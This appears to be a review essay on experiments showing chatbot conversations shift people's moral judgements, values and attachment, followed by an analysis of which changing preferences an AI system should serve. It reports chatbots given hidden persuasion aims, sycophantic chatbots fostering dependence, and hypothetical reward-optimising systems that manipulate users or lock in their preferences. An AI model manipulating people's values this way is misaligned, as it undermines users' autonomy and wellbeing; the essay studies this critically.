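In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to judge eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. After rating an act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again. The conversation was about the act itself for four of the acts, and about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, for the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

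The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden aim in the conversations about the acts. If someone had rated an act above 5, they instructed it in its prompt to lower the rating by bringing up mitigating points, such as pressure on the person or the chance to repair the damage. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot had to increase it by bringing up points such as foreseeable harm. The chatbot used questions and comparisons, and never told participants to change their rating.

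| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushing for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, although nobody seems to have asked them directly. The effect on punishment was inconsistent. There was a small overall shift straight after the conversation, but it had disappeared at the follow-up two weeks later. Participants wanted harsher punishment only at the follow-up, for acts where the chatbot had argued for strictness.

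The paper says that the effect on moral judgements grew over the two weeks. But the last two columns don't differ significantly in either of the first two rows, so the data support at most the claim that the effect persisted.

Even the persistence of the effect is less certain than it looks. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the discussed acts with neutral-chat acts whose first ratings were on the same side of 5. Straight after the conversation, only the ratings of the discussed acts had moved, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral group also fell. The check for that period compares only the second and third ratings, so it doesn't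 establish that the discussed acts ended up further from their original ratings than similar acts that nobody had discussed.

Considering an act from several sides for five minutes might also soften a strong verdict without any persuasion, and a control chat about pets doesn't rule that out. If the chatbot had pushed some high ratings even higher, the researchers could have distinguished persuasion from this moderating effect.

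The title refers to moral values, but the participants were judging particular acts. As with the political opinions in the X trial, a new judgement may reflect new beliefs about the situation rather than new values. For example, someone who becomes more lenient towards the manager may imagine that his family pressured him. The chatbot had instructions to raise considerations of this kind, so this explanation is at least as plausible as a change in values.

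### A chatbot with no side to take

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that has no secret instructions to change their mind. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether values shift even when the chatbot hasn't been told to argue for a position. They had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, each a conflict between someone's own interests and other people's. In one, a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a disabled younger sibling has signed a lease on a home two hours away.

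Participants dealt with the first and third dilemmas alone. For the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbot's prompt named no values and included an instruction not to recommend anything.

After each dilemma, participants completed a third of an established values questionnaire, Schwartz's PVQ-RR. It describes people with various aims and asks how similar the participant is to each of them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE, which covers achievement and power), conservation (CO, which covers security and tradition) and self-transcendence (ST, concern for others). Personal focus is the average of the seven items in the first two groups minus the average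 of the ten items in the last two:

$$\frac{4\,\mathrm{OC} + 3\,\mathrm{SE}}{7} - \frac{5\,\mathrm{CO} + 5\,\mathrm{ST}}{10}$$

Personal focus rose by 0.43 points after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the group that read the summary. A person's score would rise by 0.43 if she rated three of the seven personal items one point higher and changed nothing else. Self-enhancement accounted for most of the increase. Participants gave more weight to personal success, but their raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed.

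By the third dilemma, the chatbot users' personal focus no longer differed significantly from the readers', with differences ranging from −0.06 to 0.08. The median session took 29 minutes in total, so the effect faded within minutes. Between the second and third dilemmas, the chatbot users' personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 and the readers' rose by 0.11, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing. The chatbot users had not quite returned to their starting point, but the readers had moved about as far from their own.

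It isn't clear why the shift was towards personal focus. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the outputs of commercial models reflect the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations. But the conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary. Each dilemma concerned the plans of the person who brought it, and spending longer on those plans might bring personal aims to mind whatever the model's slant. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

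Neither how much participants liked or trusted the chatbot nor how many words it wrote predicted how far their values shifted. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation when they wrote their advice, but neither their advice nor their ranking of values became detectably more alike. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed modest effects. The main result is more reliable because it appeared with models from three companies.

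### Whom people want to confide in

A preference for confiding in one listener over another is easier to observe than a value. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, examined this preference in three short studies with 1,951 people in total and a month-long study with 981.

In each of the short studies, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. About two thirds chose the AI. They thought a stranger would be more judgemental, while those who chose a human expected the stranger to be more supportive. In the second and third studies only, the researchers then randomly assigned each person, regardless of preference, to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or another participant. The second study used GPT-4o, and the third repeated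 it with Claude Opus 4.6.

People rated the AI above the human listeners only if they had asked for an AI. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI rated the conversation about as highly as people who talked with a human, though they were somewhat more satisfied. Another language model found no difference in empathy between the AI's replies to people who had wanted an AI and its replies to those who had wanted a human, which suggests that the two groups received similar replies differently.

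After the conversation, 70% of those who had talked with an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked with a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking with an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But most of the gap seems to come from people who talked with a human stranger and became more willing to do so again. Based on the group sizes the paper reports, the share preferring an AI fell from 62% to 46% among people who talked with a human, and barely changed, from 68% to 70%, among those who talked with an AI. (This comparison isn't in the paper, and it is rough because the two questions differed slightly.) Those who talked with a human also rated their listener as much less judgemental than they had expected.

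In the 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. They could say yes to both.

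| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans only when conversations turned personal. This is accurate for the shift away from humans, where only the personal group differed significantly from the non-personal group. But interest in confiding in an AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group, although fewer than a tenth of the open-ended group's conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43% of the personal group's. The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day, so daily use alone doesn't explain the change.

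Shi and colleagues analysed only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled participants who met all their requirements, and people who keep up a daily chat for a month may be unusually open to chatbots. The study also recorded what people said they would choose, but not whom they later confided in.

Even if the shift is real, people may have learned that an AI can offer what they always wanted from a listener, rather than changed what they want. Consistent with this, participants in the short studies rated the AI's emotional support about a point higher after five minutes with it.

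### Liking it less and missing it more

A chatbot's warmth may affect what people want from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the warmth of the language model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity at an adjustable strength. They made five versions, ranging from cold and formal to joking, affectionate and ready to talk about itself. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

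In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful. Moderate warmth worked best, and the warmest version put some people off.

Attachment followed a different course. People with a warm version felt sadder when their weekly conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100. This sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting separating from liking, which psychologists also observe in dependence on drugs or gambling. They found no discernible benefit to psychological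 or social health after four weeks.

The comparison with dependence needs some caution, because most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People are often sad when something ends, even if they only mildly enjoyed it. But participants who had used warm versions also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, which sadness about the ending explains less well.

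By these results, a company that compares chatbots by how people rate single conversations would credit warmth with almost three times the advantage it still has after a month. The rating is a poor proxy for lasting appeal here, even though nobody has tried to game it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, with scores rising by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. That trend is consistent with companies optimising for first impressions, but it doesn't show that this is the cause.

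Attitudes to one chatbot may carry over to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk once a week with a plain test chatbot. By the third week, the way they saw it was getting closer to the way they saw their own companion. The study concerns how people see a chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about what they want.

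### Repetition had more effect than personalisation

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot that remembers its users influences them more. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One group's chatbot kept summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey about the participant's life, and a third's started from nothing each day.

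Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they said they had disclosed, whether they regretted sharing it, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance. Kirk and colleagues had also varied whether the model could use earlier conversations, and found no effect on how much people liked it. In both of these large trials, memory mattered less to a chatbot's appeal than one might expect.

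Repeated sessions had clearer effects. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent. By the end, they were also more willing to say that it is acceptable for people to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. These opinions are closer to values than liking a particular chatbot is. But the study had no comparison group that took the survey twice without talking to an AI, so it is unclear how much of the change came from repeating the survey.

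The conversations may also have affected participants' relationships with other people. After five days, those with the memory-based or unpersonalised chatbot were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. Those whose chatbot had the survey profile showed no such decline for friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot with a survey profile feels more like a machine and so is a less natural substitute for a friend. However, the difference between the survey-profile and unpersonalised groups was significant for experts but only marginal for friends, so the finding may not need such an elaborate explanation.

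Flattering chatbots have also affected how people relate to each other. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who used one became less satisfied with their interactions with other people, although they spent no less time with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering advice made people less willing to repair a conflict and more inclined to use the chatbot again.

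### Why some changes last

The experiments stopped measuring at very different points, which explains some of the apparent disagreement about persistence.

| Study | Contact with the AI | Main change | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | 5 minutes per act, with a hidden aim | Judgement of the act moved 0.7 to 1.5 points out of 9 | Two weeks later, still present |
| Rahman and colleagues | Up to 10 minutes, no side taken | Personal focus up 0.31 to 0.43 points | Next task, gone |
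| Shi and colleagues, short studies | 5 minutes | 70% would choose an AI next time, against 46% after a human | Straight after |
| Shi and colleagues, month-long study | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Up to 12 percentage points more would confide in an AI | End of the 28 days |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | 6 points out of 100 more sadness at parting from a warm version | End of the four weeks |
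| Akbulut and colleagues | 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days | Less comfort asking people for advice, in two groups of three | After the fifth session |

Only the first two rows allow a comparison of lasting and passing effects. Those two experiments also asked different questions, so they can't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts while undirected drift fades. Teng and colleagues asked people about the same eight acts each time, so participants could remember the arguments about the manager or simply repeat their last rating. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, so there was no earlier answer to repeat. They might have found a lasting change in the advice if they had returned to the second dilemma a fortnight later, and Teng and colleagues might have found that the conversation about the manager had no effect on ratings of a ninth act involving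 favouritism.

The kind of change probably matters too. A recent conversation makes some considerations easier to bring to mind, and psychologists have found that this kind of influence weakens over time. A reason someone has accepted lasts longer because she can recall it whenever the question comes up. This difference would explain both results, as well as a finding Rahman and colleagues cite that long conversations with a language model lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

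Rahman and colleagues also cite a half-hour exercise, without a chatbot, designed to make people care more about others. Its effects were still detectable four weeks later, so value shifts don't always fade as quickly as they did in their own study. The exercise was longer and aimed to move values in a particular direction, but no experiment has yet varied length and direction separately while asking everyone the same questions afterwards.

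Deliberate persuasion and undirected drift would call for different responses even if their effects lasted equally long. Somebody chose the direction in which Teng and colleagues' chatbot pushed users, and an auditor could find it by reading the prompt. Rahman and colleagues' prompt specified no direction, and users' opinions of the chatbot did not reveal the shift either, so an auditor would have to compare many users' values before and after the conversations.

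An effect that fades in minutes can still matter if people consult a chatbot just before making a decision. A woman might ask about a job offer, become slightly more concerned with her own success, and accept the job before the effect fades. She would still have the job after her priorities returned to normal. If she asks before every large decision, the chatbot may influence each one slightly in the same direction, though a survey on an ordinary day would show no change in her values.

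### Influence on people without a closed loop

All of these experiments tested how a chatbot affects people, which is half of the loop. The researchers set the chatbot's objective before the first conversation and didn't retrain it on participants' responses. The memory-based chatbot in Akbulut and colleagues' study came slightly closer to a loop, because each day's conversation depended on what the user had said before. But it only adapted its advice to the user and didn't learn to win higher ratings. The results therefore can't show how a chatbot would affect people's values if their changed responses kept altering its objective. They also don't rule out larger effects than those in the table.

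Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closer to studying the whole feedback loop in a series of experiments with 1,401 people. They found that interactions between people and AI amplified people's biases significantly more than interactions between people did. They attribute this to AI systems' tendency to amplify biases and to people perceiving AI systems differently from how they perceive other people.

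A simple case shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose 55% of people call an ambiguous face sad, and a system trained on their answers always gives the most common one. It then calls the face sad every time. If seeing its answer moves people a tenth of the way towards it, 59.5% of them will call the face sad in the next round, and about 64% in the round after that. The system's answer never changes, yet people keep moving towards it. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

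If the face is exactly halfway between sad and happy, 64% is too many. Like the lock-in theorem, this result is harder to apply to values, because researchers have no such midpoint for how much a person should care about her own success compared with her family's. They could repeat the loop with a values questionnaire and measure how far people's answers moved, but they would need another standard to judge whether the shift was a distortion.

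## If preferences change, which ones should a system serve?

Carroll and colleagues open their paper on changing reward functions with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it will go against one of her requests.

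Alice could make her second request in the same words for any of three reasons. Her doctor may have given her the all-clear, and she may have decided that she was being too strict. She may still want to eat well but be tired and hungry, as she anticipated when she made the first request. Or the assistant may have caused the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her health worries pleased her more than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, although the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

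### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when a person's preferences change. They differ mainly in which version of the person scores the system's actions. The table refers to three people from earlier examples: Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist; Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her off the sofa; and the reader who likes clickbait now but trusts the service less afterwards. Derek's case follows.

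| Objective | What the system aims for | Intuition | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total when the person scores each step as she is at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Converting Bob pays from the third step |
| Final reward | The highest total when the person scores every step as she is at the end | People judge better in hindsight | Converting Bob pays even over one step |
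| Initial reward | The highest total when the person scores every step as she was at the start | If later preferences don't count, there is no reason to change them | Derek, and reward lock-in |
| Natural-shifts reward | The highest total when the person scores each step as she would probably have been without the system | People should be free to develop, but the system shouldn't profit from its own influence | Derek again |
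| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward that leaves preferences to develop as they would have without the system | With influence ruled out, real-time reward is safe | Diana never gets a nudge |
| Myopic reward | The highest score for the current step, from the person as she is now | A system that ignores the future can't profit from changing it | The clickbait reader |
| Privileged reward | The highest total on one chosen set of preferences | Some preferences are the right ones | Somebody has to choose them, and serving them can still change the person |
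| Unambiguous desirability | A result that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Nobody she might become has grounds for complaint | Often only inaction qualifies, as with Diana |

Final reward makes influence easier than real-time reward does. Over a single step, the natural Bob scores seeing a conspiracy theory at −100, so real-time reward favours leaving him alone. Final reward favours showing it to him, because it uses the score he gives afterwards, which is 100, compared with 10 for being left alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery in it has already affected them.

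Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious of the eight. A policy $\pi$ meets the condition if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{noop}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

for every cognitive state $\theta$ that the person could reach. From the policies that qualify, the system picks one that no other qualifying policy could improve on for one version of the person without costing another. Some influence passes. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook would prefer to have become a cook and the teacher a teacher, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In most cases, though, at least one version of the person would rather the system did nothing.

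### Derek the poet

Derek's case shows why initial reward, the obvious remedy for a system that changes people to suit its objective, doesn't work. Carroll and colleagues adapt the case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

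In the paper, Derek scores each step of his new life at −10 once he has become an unhappy poet. Suppose that, while he is still ambitious, he scores each step of poetry at 10, and that he always scores his ordinary life at 0. By his initial preferences, five steps of poetry are worth 50 and five steps of ordinary life are worth 0, so the assistant makes him a poet. As he lived through them, Derek would score the first step at 10 and the other four at −10, for a total of −30. The assistant would do the same even if the poet's misery were a hundred times worse, because it counts only Derek's initial preferences.

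The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, which happens because living the life he wanted changes what he wants. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet if the assistant had left him alone. Under final reward, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. He ends up ambitious again and gives high scores to the years he hated.

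Someone could defend the assistant's first push. Derek expected to be unhappy and wanted to be a poet anyway, and a person can reasonably care more about writing good poems than about being happy. It is much harder to defend continuing to push him once he knows what the life is like and wants to leave it.

### Reward lock-in

Optimising initial reward can also keep people from changing when they otherwise would. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, by which they mean a system unnaturally holding one person's preferences in place, rather than a whole population that has stopped learning. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the policy that maximises initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to push him back if he recovers. Asking him again periodically wouldn't necessarily help, because he would restate the preference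 that the system has been maintaining.

The paper illustrates lock-in with a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. At first the player cares only about the score and delivering finished dishes, but doing any task makes him enjoy it more. At one point he wanders across the kitchen and could easily drop an onion into a pot on his way back, which would raise the score. A robot that serves his initial preferences has reason to block him, because if he learned to like handling onions, he would deliver fewer dishes.

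The simplest reply to Bob's case, that a system should stick to what the person wanted before it arrived, is therefore not enough.

### Why the formulas can't choose

Bob's and Diana's cases are formally identical, and Carroll and colleagues use this to argue against any general formula. A system that might face either case must treat Bob and Diana alike if its rule depends only on the mathematical structure. Anyone who wants them treated differently must therefore think the rule is wrong about one of them.

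One could reply that a fuller model would tell the cases apart. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer, or the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends on leaving out such details, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant, or that people's feedback would reveal it. Anyone who makes this reply also accepts that scores from before and after a change aren't enough, because they don't show whether someone lied to Bob or whether Diana asked for the nudges.

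Treating the person's cognitive state as part of the world and using one fixed reward function doesn't help designers choose an objective either. They can write any of the objectives in that form, so the form gives them no reason to pick one over another.

### Past and future selves

Philosophers have studied this problem in decisions people make for themselves. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discussed the present-aim theory, under which it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. He also discussed the self-interest theory, under which one should do what will be best for oneself in the long run. Carroll and colleagues consider the present-aim theory roughly equivalent to initial reward. In an earlier essay, Parfit considered judging a life as a whole, from no particular time, but concluded that people cannot do this in practice because they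 always judge from some point within their lives.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) looks for a compromise between the values a person holds at different times. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He proposes to treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves and decide by a weighted average of their values.

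One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values, and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on the values of their jobs, and if she joined the police, the work would suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. To use invented numbers, suppose she scores conservation at 7 both now and later, and police work at 3 now but 8 once she is a police officer. If her present self has weight $w$ and her later self has weight $1-w$, police work is worth $3w + 8(1-w)$, which is more than 7 only when $w$ is below 0.2. An AI careers adviser could do this sum easily, but whoever set $w$ would be deciding which career it recommended.

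The sum also assumes that an 8 from one self means as much as an 8 from another, which Carroll and colleagues question in Bob's case too. They add that resetting the weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans. If Alice's assistant always gave most weight to her current self, it might plan a week of salads every Monday and abandon the plan every Friday.

Two more of Pettigrew's cases suggest that no single weight suits every past preference. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has completely lost the desire and now wants to study physics. When friends invite her to join a band, her old ambition seems to give her little reason to accept. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he expects to prefer leaving the money to his children by the time he retires. Pettigrew compares him to Parfit's young Russian nobleman, who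 arranges to give away the land he will inherit because he fears his ideals will fade.

Like the nobleman's arrangement, Alice's first request was about her later preferences, and she made it because she expected to have them. Blandine's ambition to play music included no instruction to ignore a future change of mind. This difference is a reason to give Alice's request more weight than an ordinary old preference, but not unlimited weight, since she may not have foreseen her recovery.

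### Being glad afterwards

Another approach is to let the person decide after their preferences have changed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argued that many nudges, small changes to how options are presented, should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The criterion appeals to liberals because it defers to the chooser rather than to an official's idea of a good life.

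People's own judgements don't always settle which preferences a system should serve. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that for some life-changing decisions people might be happy with either choice. Someone who becomes a parent may be glad of it, but might have been equally glad to remain childless. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that they teach people what the experience is like, which they could not have known otherwise, and change central features of a person, such as their core preferences. Paul and Sunstein suggest that looking at welfare directly might settle such cases, though they see serious difficulties in comparing the two lives.

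Conversely, a person may regret whichever option she chooses. Pettigrew gives the example of Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until her own book no longer meets them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

Even clear and sincere gladness about a choice can be poor evidence that the choice was good. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's examples, wants a baby but currently has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk disappears if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child so much that she will be glad she had that child and not another. Most people would still advise her to wait. Her gladness would be unreliable, even though nobody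 had manipulated her, because it would come from an attachment that the choice itself created.

As Carroll and colleagues report, Pettigrew proposed a stronger test for nudges in 2022: the person must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Deborah's choice to conceive fails this test, as it should. Unambiguous desirability extends the same idea to long sequences of actions, but Pettigrew's test uses a person's overall judgement, which can already take her other selves into account. Diana might hate a nudge while she is tired and still judge, on the whole, that the trainer should give it. Under unambiguous desirability, her tired self's scores alone would rule it out.

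People can also be content because they have stopped wanting what they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined this kind of unintended change, which produces what are called adaptive preferences. The title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If a viewer gradually loses interest in cooking because her feed has few good recipes, she is satisfied with the feed partly because she no longer wants what it lacks.

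Adapting is sometimes good for people. A runner with ruined knees who comes to love swimming is better off than one who spends years longing to run. But his contentment doesn't show that ruining his knees was good for him, and a feed's developers shouldn't count a viewer's contentment with few recipes as a success. They would learn more by offering her good recipes again and seeing whether she wants them.

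### How the change came about

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* focuses on how preferences change rather than which ones a system should serve. Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The requirement not to prevent legitimate changes covers the robot that blocks the player's onion, a case that a rule prohibiting only influence could miss.

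Ammann judges whether a value change is legitimate by how it happens, not by whether the new value is good. She compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. The other joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Ammann's provisional criterion is how far the person directs the change, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. A third person, who becomes obsessed with jazz through a recommender system, falls in between. Nobody coerced them, but they didn't go looking for jazz, and a feed can weaken a person's ability to step back.

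The ability to stop can't be strictly necessary. Someone who knows she would walk out of a clinic on the third day may check into one that won't let her leave for a month. She gives up control during the process, but she agreed to it beforehand with a good idea of what it would do to her, and that can make up for some of the lost control.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. Any system that alters people's behaviour is likely to change some of their preferences, since people often come to like what they find themselves doing. A change alone therefore doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong. Franklin and colleagues don't draw an exact boundary, but they collect proposals from other writers. One is that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage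 people's capacity for reflective choice. Another is that preferences are objectionable if a person can't correctly explain them because she was unaware of what caused them, but that learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable.

They also cite the view that influence should help people towards their existing goals without changing their ultimate ones. That restriction is sensible for a tax office, but it is too strict as a general test of permissible preference change, because a good teacher, a novel or a friend can give someone an aim she didn't have before.

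### What people want to want

Franklin and colleagues say that what is missing is people's meta-preferences, such as when someone who has a racist reaction wishes they didn't. They call meta-preferences about how a preference forms "preference-change preferences".

Pettigrew's Giang has a meta-preference in favour of change. He values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail would gradually have that effect. A system that served only his present tastes would send him serious books, and one that tried to preserve those tastes might steer him away from Gail. Giang's meta-preference instead supports helping him change in the direction and to the degree he has chosen, since he doesn't want to lose his seriousness altogether.

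Many philosophers would instead serve the preferences a person would have with full information and time to reflect calmly, which is a form of privileged reward. Franklin and colleagues reply that this assumes a meta-preference for calm reflection. Some people feel that their truest preferences appear when they are emotional, and there is evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A person's idealised preferences therefore depend on which conditions that person trusts.

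Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A man who loves football but vaguely wishes he liked opera would not want an assistant to cancel his football season ticket.

The model of changing reward functions can express meta-preferences only indirectly. In it, people use a score $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ to rate what the system does to the world. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a fuller version could also let them rate a move from one cognitive state to another. Bob could then give a low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and not only to the theories.

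### A tutor and a feed

Suppose a pupil mildly dislikes mathematics and a social media user mildly dislikes angry posts. Over a year, a tutor leads the pupil to look forward to mathematics, and a feed leads the user to look forward to angry posts. Both people say they are glad of the change. The tutor chose puzzles he thought the pupil would enjoy and explained what he was doing, while the feed's developers ranked posts by predicted viewing time.

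| Criterion | Tutor | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward over a long enough horizon | Passes | Passes |
| The person's initial scores | Fails | Fails |
| Preferences develop as they would have without the influence | Fails | Fails |
| The person is glad afterwards | Passes | Passes |
| At least as good as inaction on every version's scores | Fails | Fails |
| The person can understand and redirect the change | Largely passes | Largely fails |
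| The person's earlier meta-preferences | Passes if he wanted to like mathematics | Fails if he didn't want to enjoy anger |

Only the tests of process and of meta-preferences distinguish the tutor from the feed. The other tests use scores or comparisons with inaction, which don't differ between the two cases. Initial reward could favour the tutor if the pupil already wanted something that mathematics would help him get, such as a place at a particular school, but the tutor would then get no credit for the pupil's love of mathematics itself.

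The baseline test, which compares a person's preferences with those they would have had without the system, is the least suited to judging these changes. It can help measure how much of a change the tutor or the feed caused, but it doesn't show that those other preferences were better, or even freer from influence. Without the tutor, the pupil might have listened to an older brother who told him that mathematics was boring.

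Judging by endorsement and judging by process can give different results if the tutor secretly makes the early puzzles easier than he claims, so that the pupil feels clever. The tutor does worse on process because the pupil can't understand what is happening, but the pupil might hear about the trick years later and laugh. The feed's user might react differently to learning that the company had chosen each post because angry people stay longer. It therefore helps to tell people how the change came about before asking whether they are glad of it. If they are still glad, that is better evidence than gladness that depends on not knowing. It isn't conclusive, because Deborah would also be glad with full knowledge.

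Now suppose the user subscribes to a newsletter full of angry commentary. He knows it will make him angrier, wants that, and can cancel at any time. The change in his preferences meets the criteria for process, meta-preferences, and endorsement before and after. Many people would still object, because his family and his political opponents have to live with his anger. None of the criteria in the table account for this objection, since they all concern only the person whose preferences change.

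The pupil's case is different because a child may have no opinion about what sort of person to become. Meta-preferences then give little guidance, and adults decide for him. People accept this more readily from a tutor, who has a duty to the pupil and answers to his parents, than from a company paid by the minute. They also accept it because they judge that mathematics will be good for him. Anyone who makes that judgement has gone beyond procedure and favoured one set of preferences, and should be ready to defend the choice.

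### When the system shapes meta-preferences too

The obvious objection to relying on meta-preferences is that a system can change those too, as often happens in value capture. The feed might gradually lead its user to believe that calm people are complacent and decent people are always angry. He would then enjoy the outrage and also want to be someone who enjoys it.

Carroll and colleagues cite the economist David George, who argued in 2001 that most changes affect ordinary preferences, and that a person's second-order preferences can still be used to judge those changes if the two kinds of preference don't change together. This may well hold for a taste for feud clips. It is less reassuring about chatbots, which talk with people about how they ought to live and so might change their second-order preferences too. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study became more accepting of seeking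 friendship from a chatbot, though perhaps not because of the conversations.

A designer could rely on the meta-preferences that people had before they used the system. The designer would then still count the feed user's original objection to becoming angrier. But this recreates reward lock-in at the level of meta-preferences. A man who grew up believing that he should hide every sign of sadness might talk to a chatbot for a year and come to think that this belief had hurt him. If the chatbot's developers treated his original meta-preference as final, they would have to count his relief as harm.

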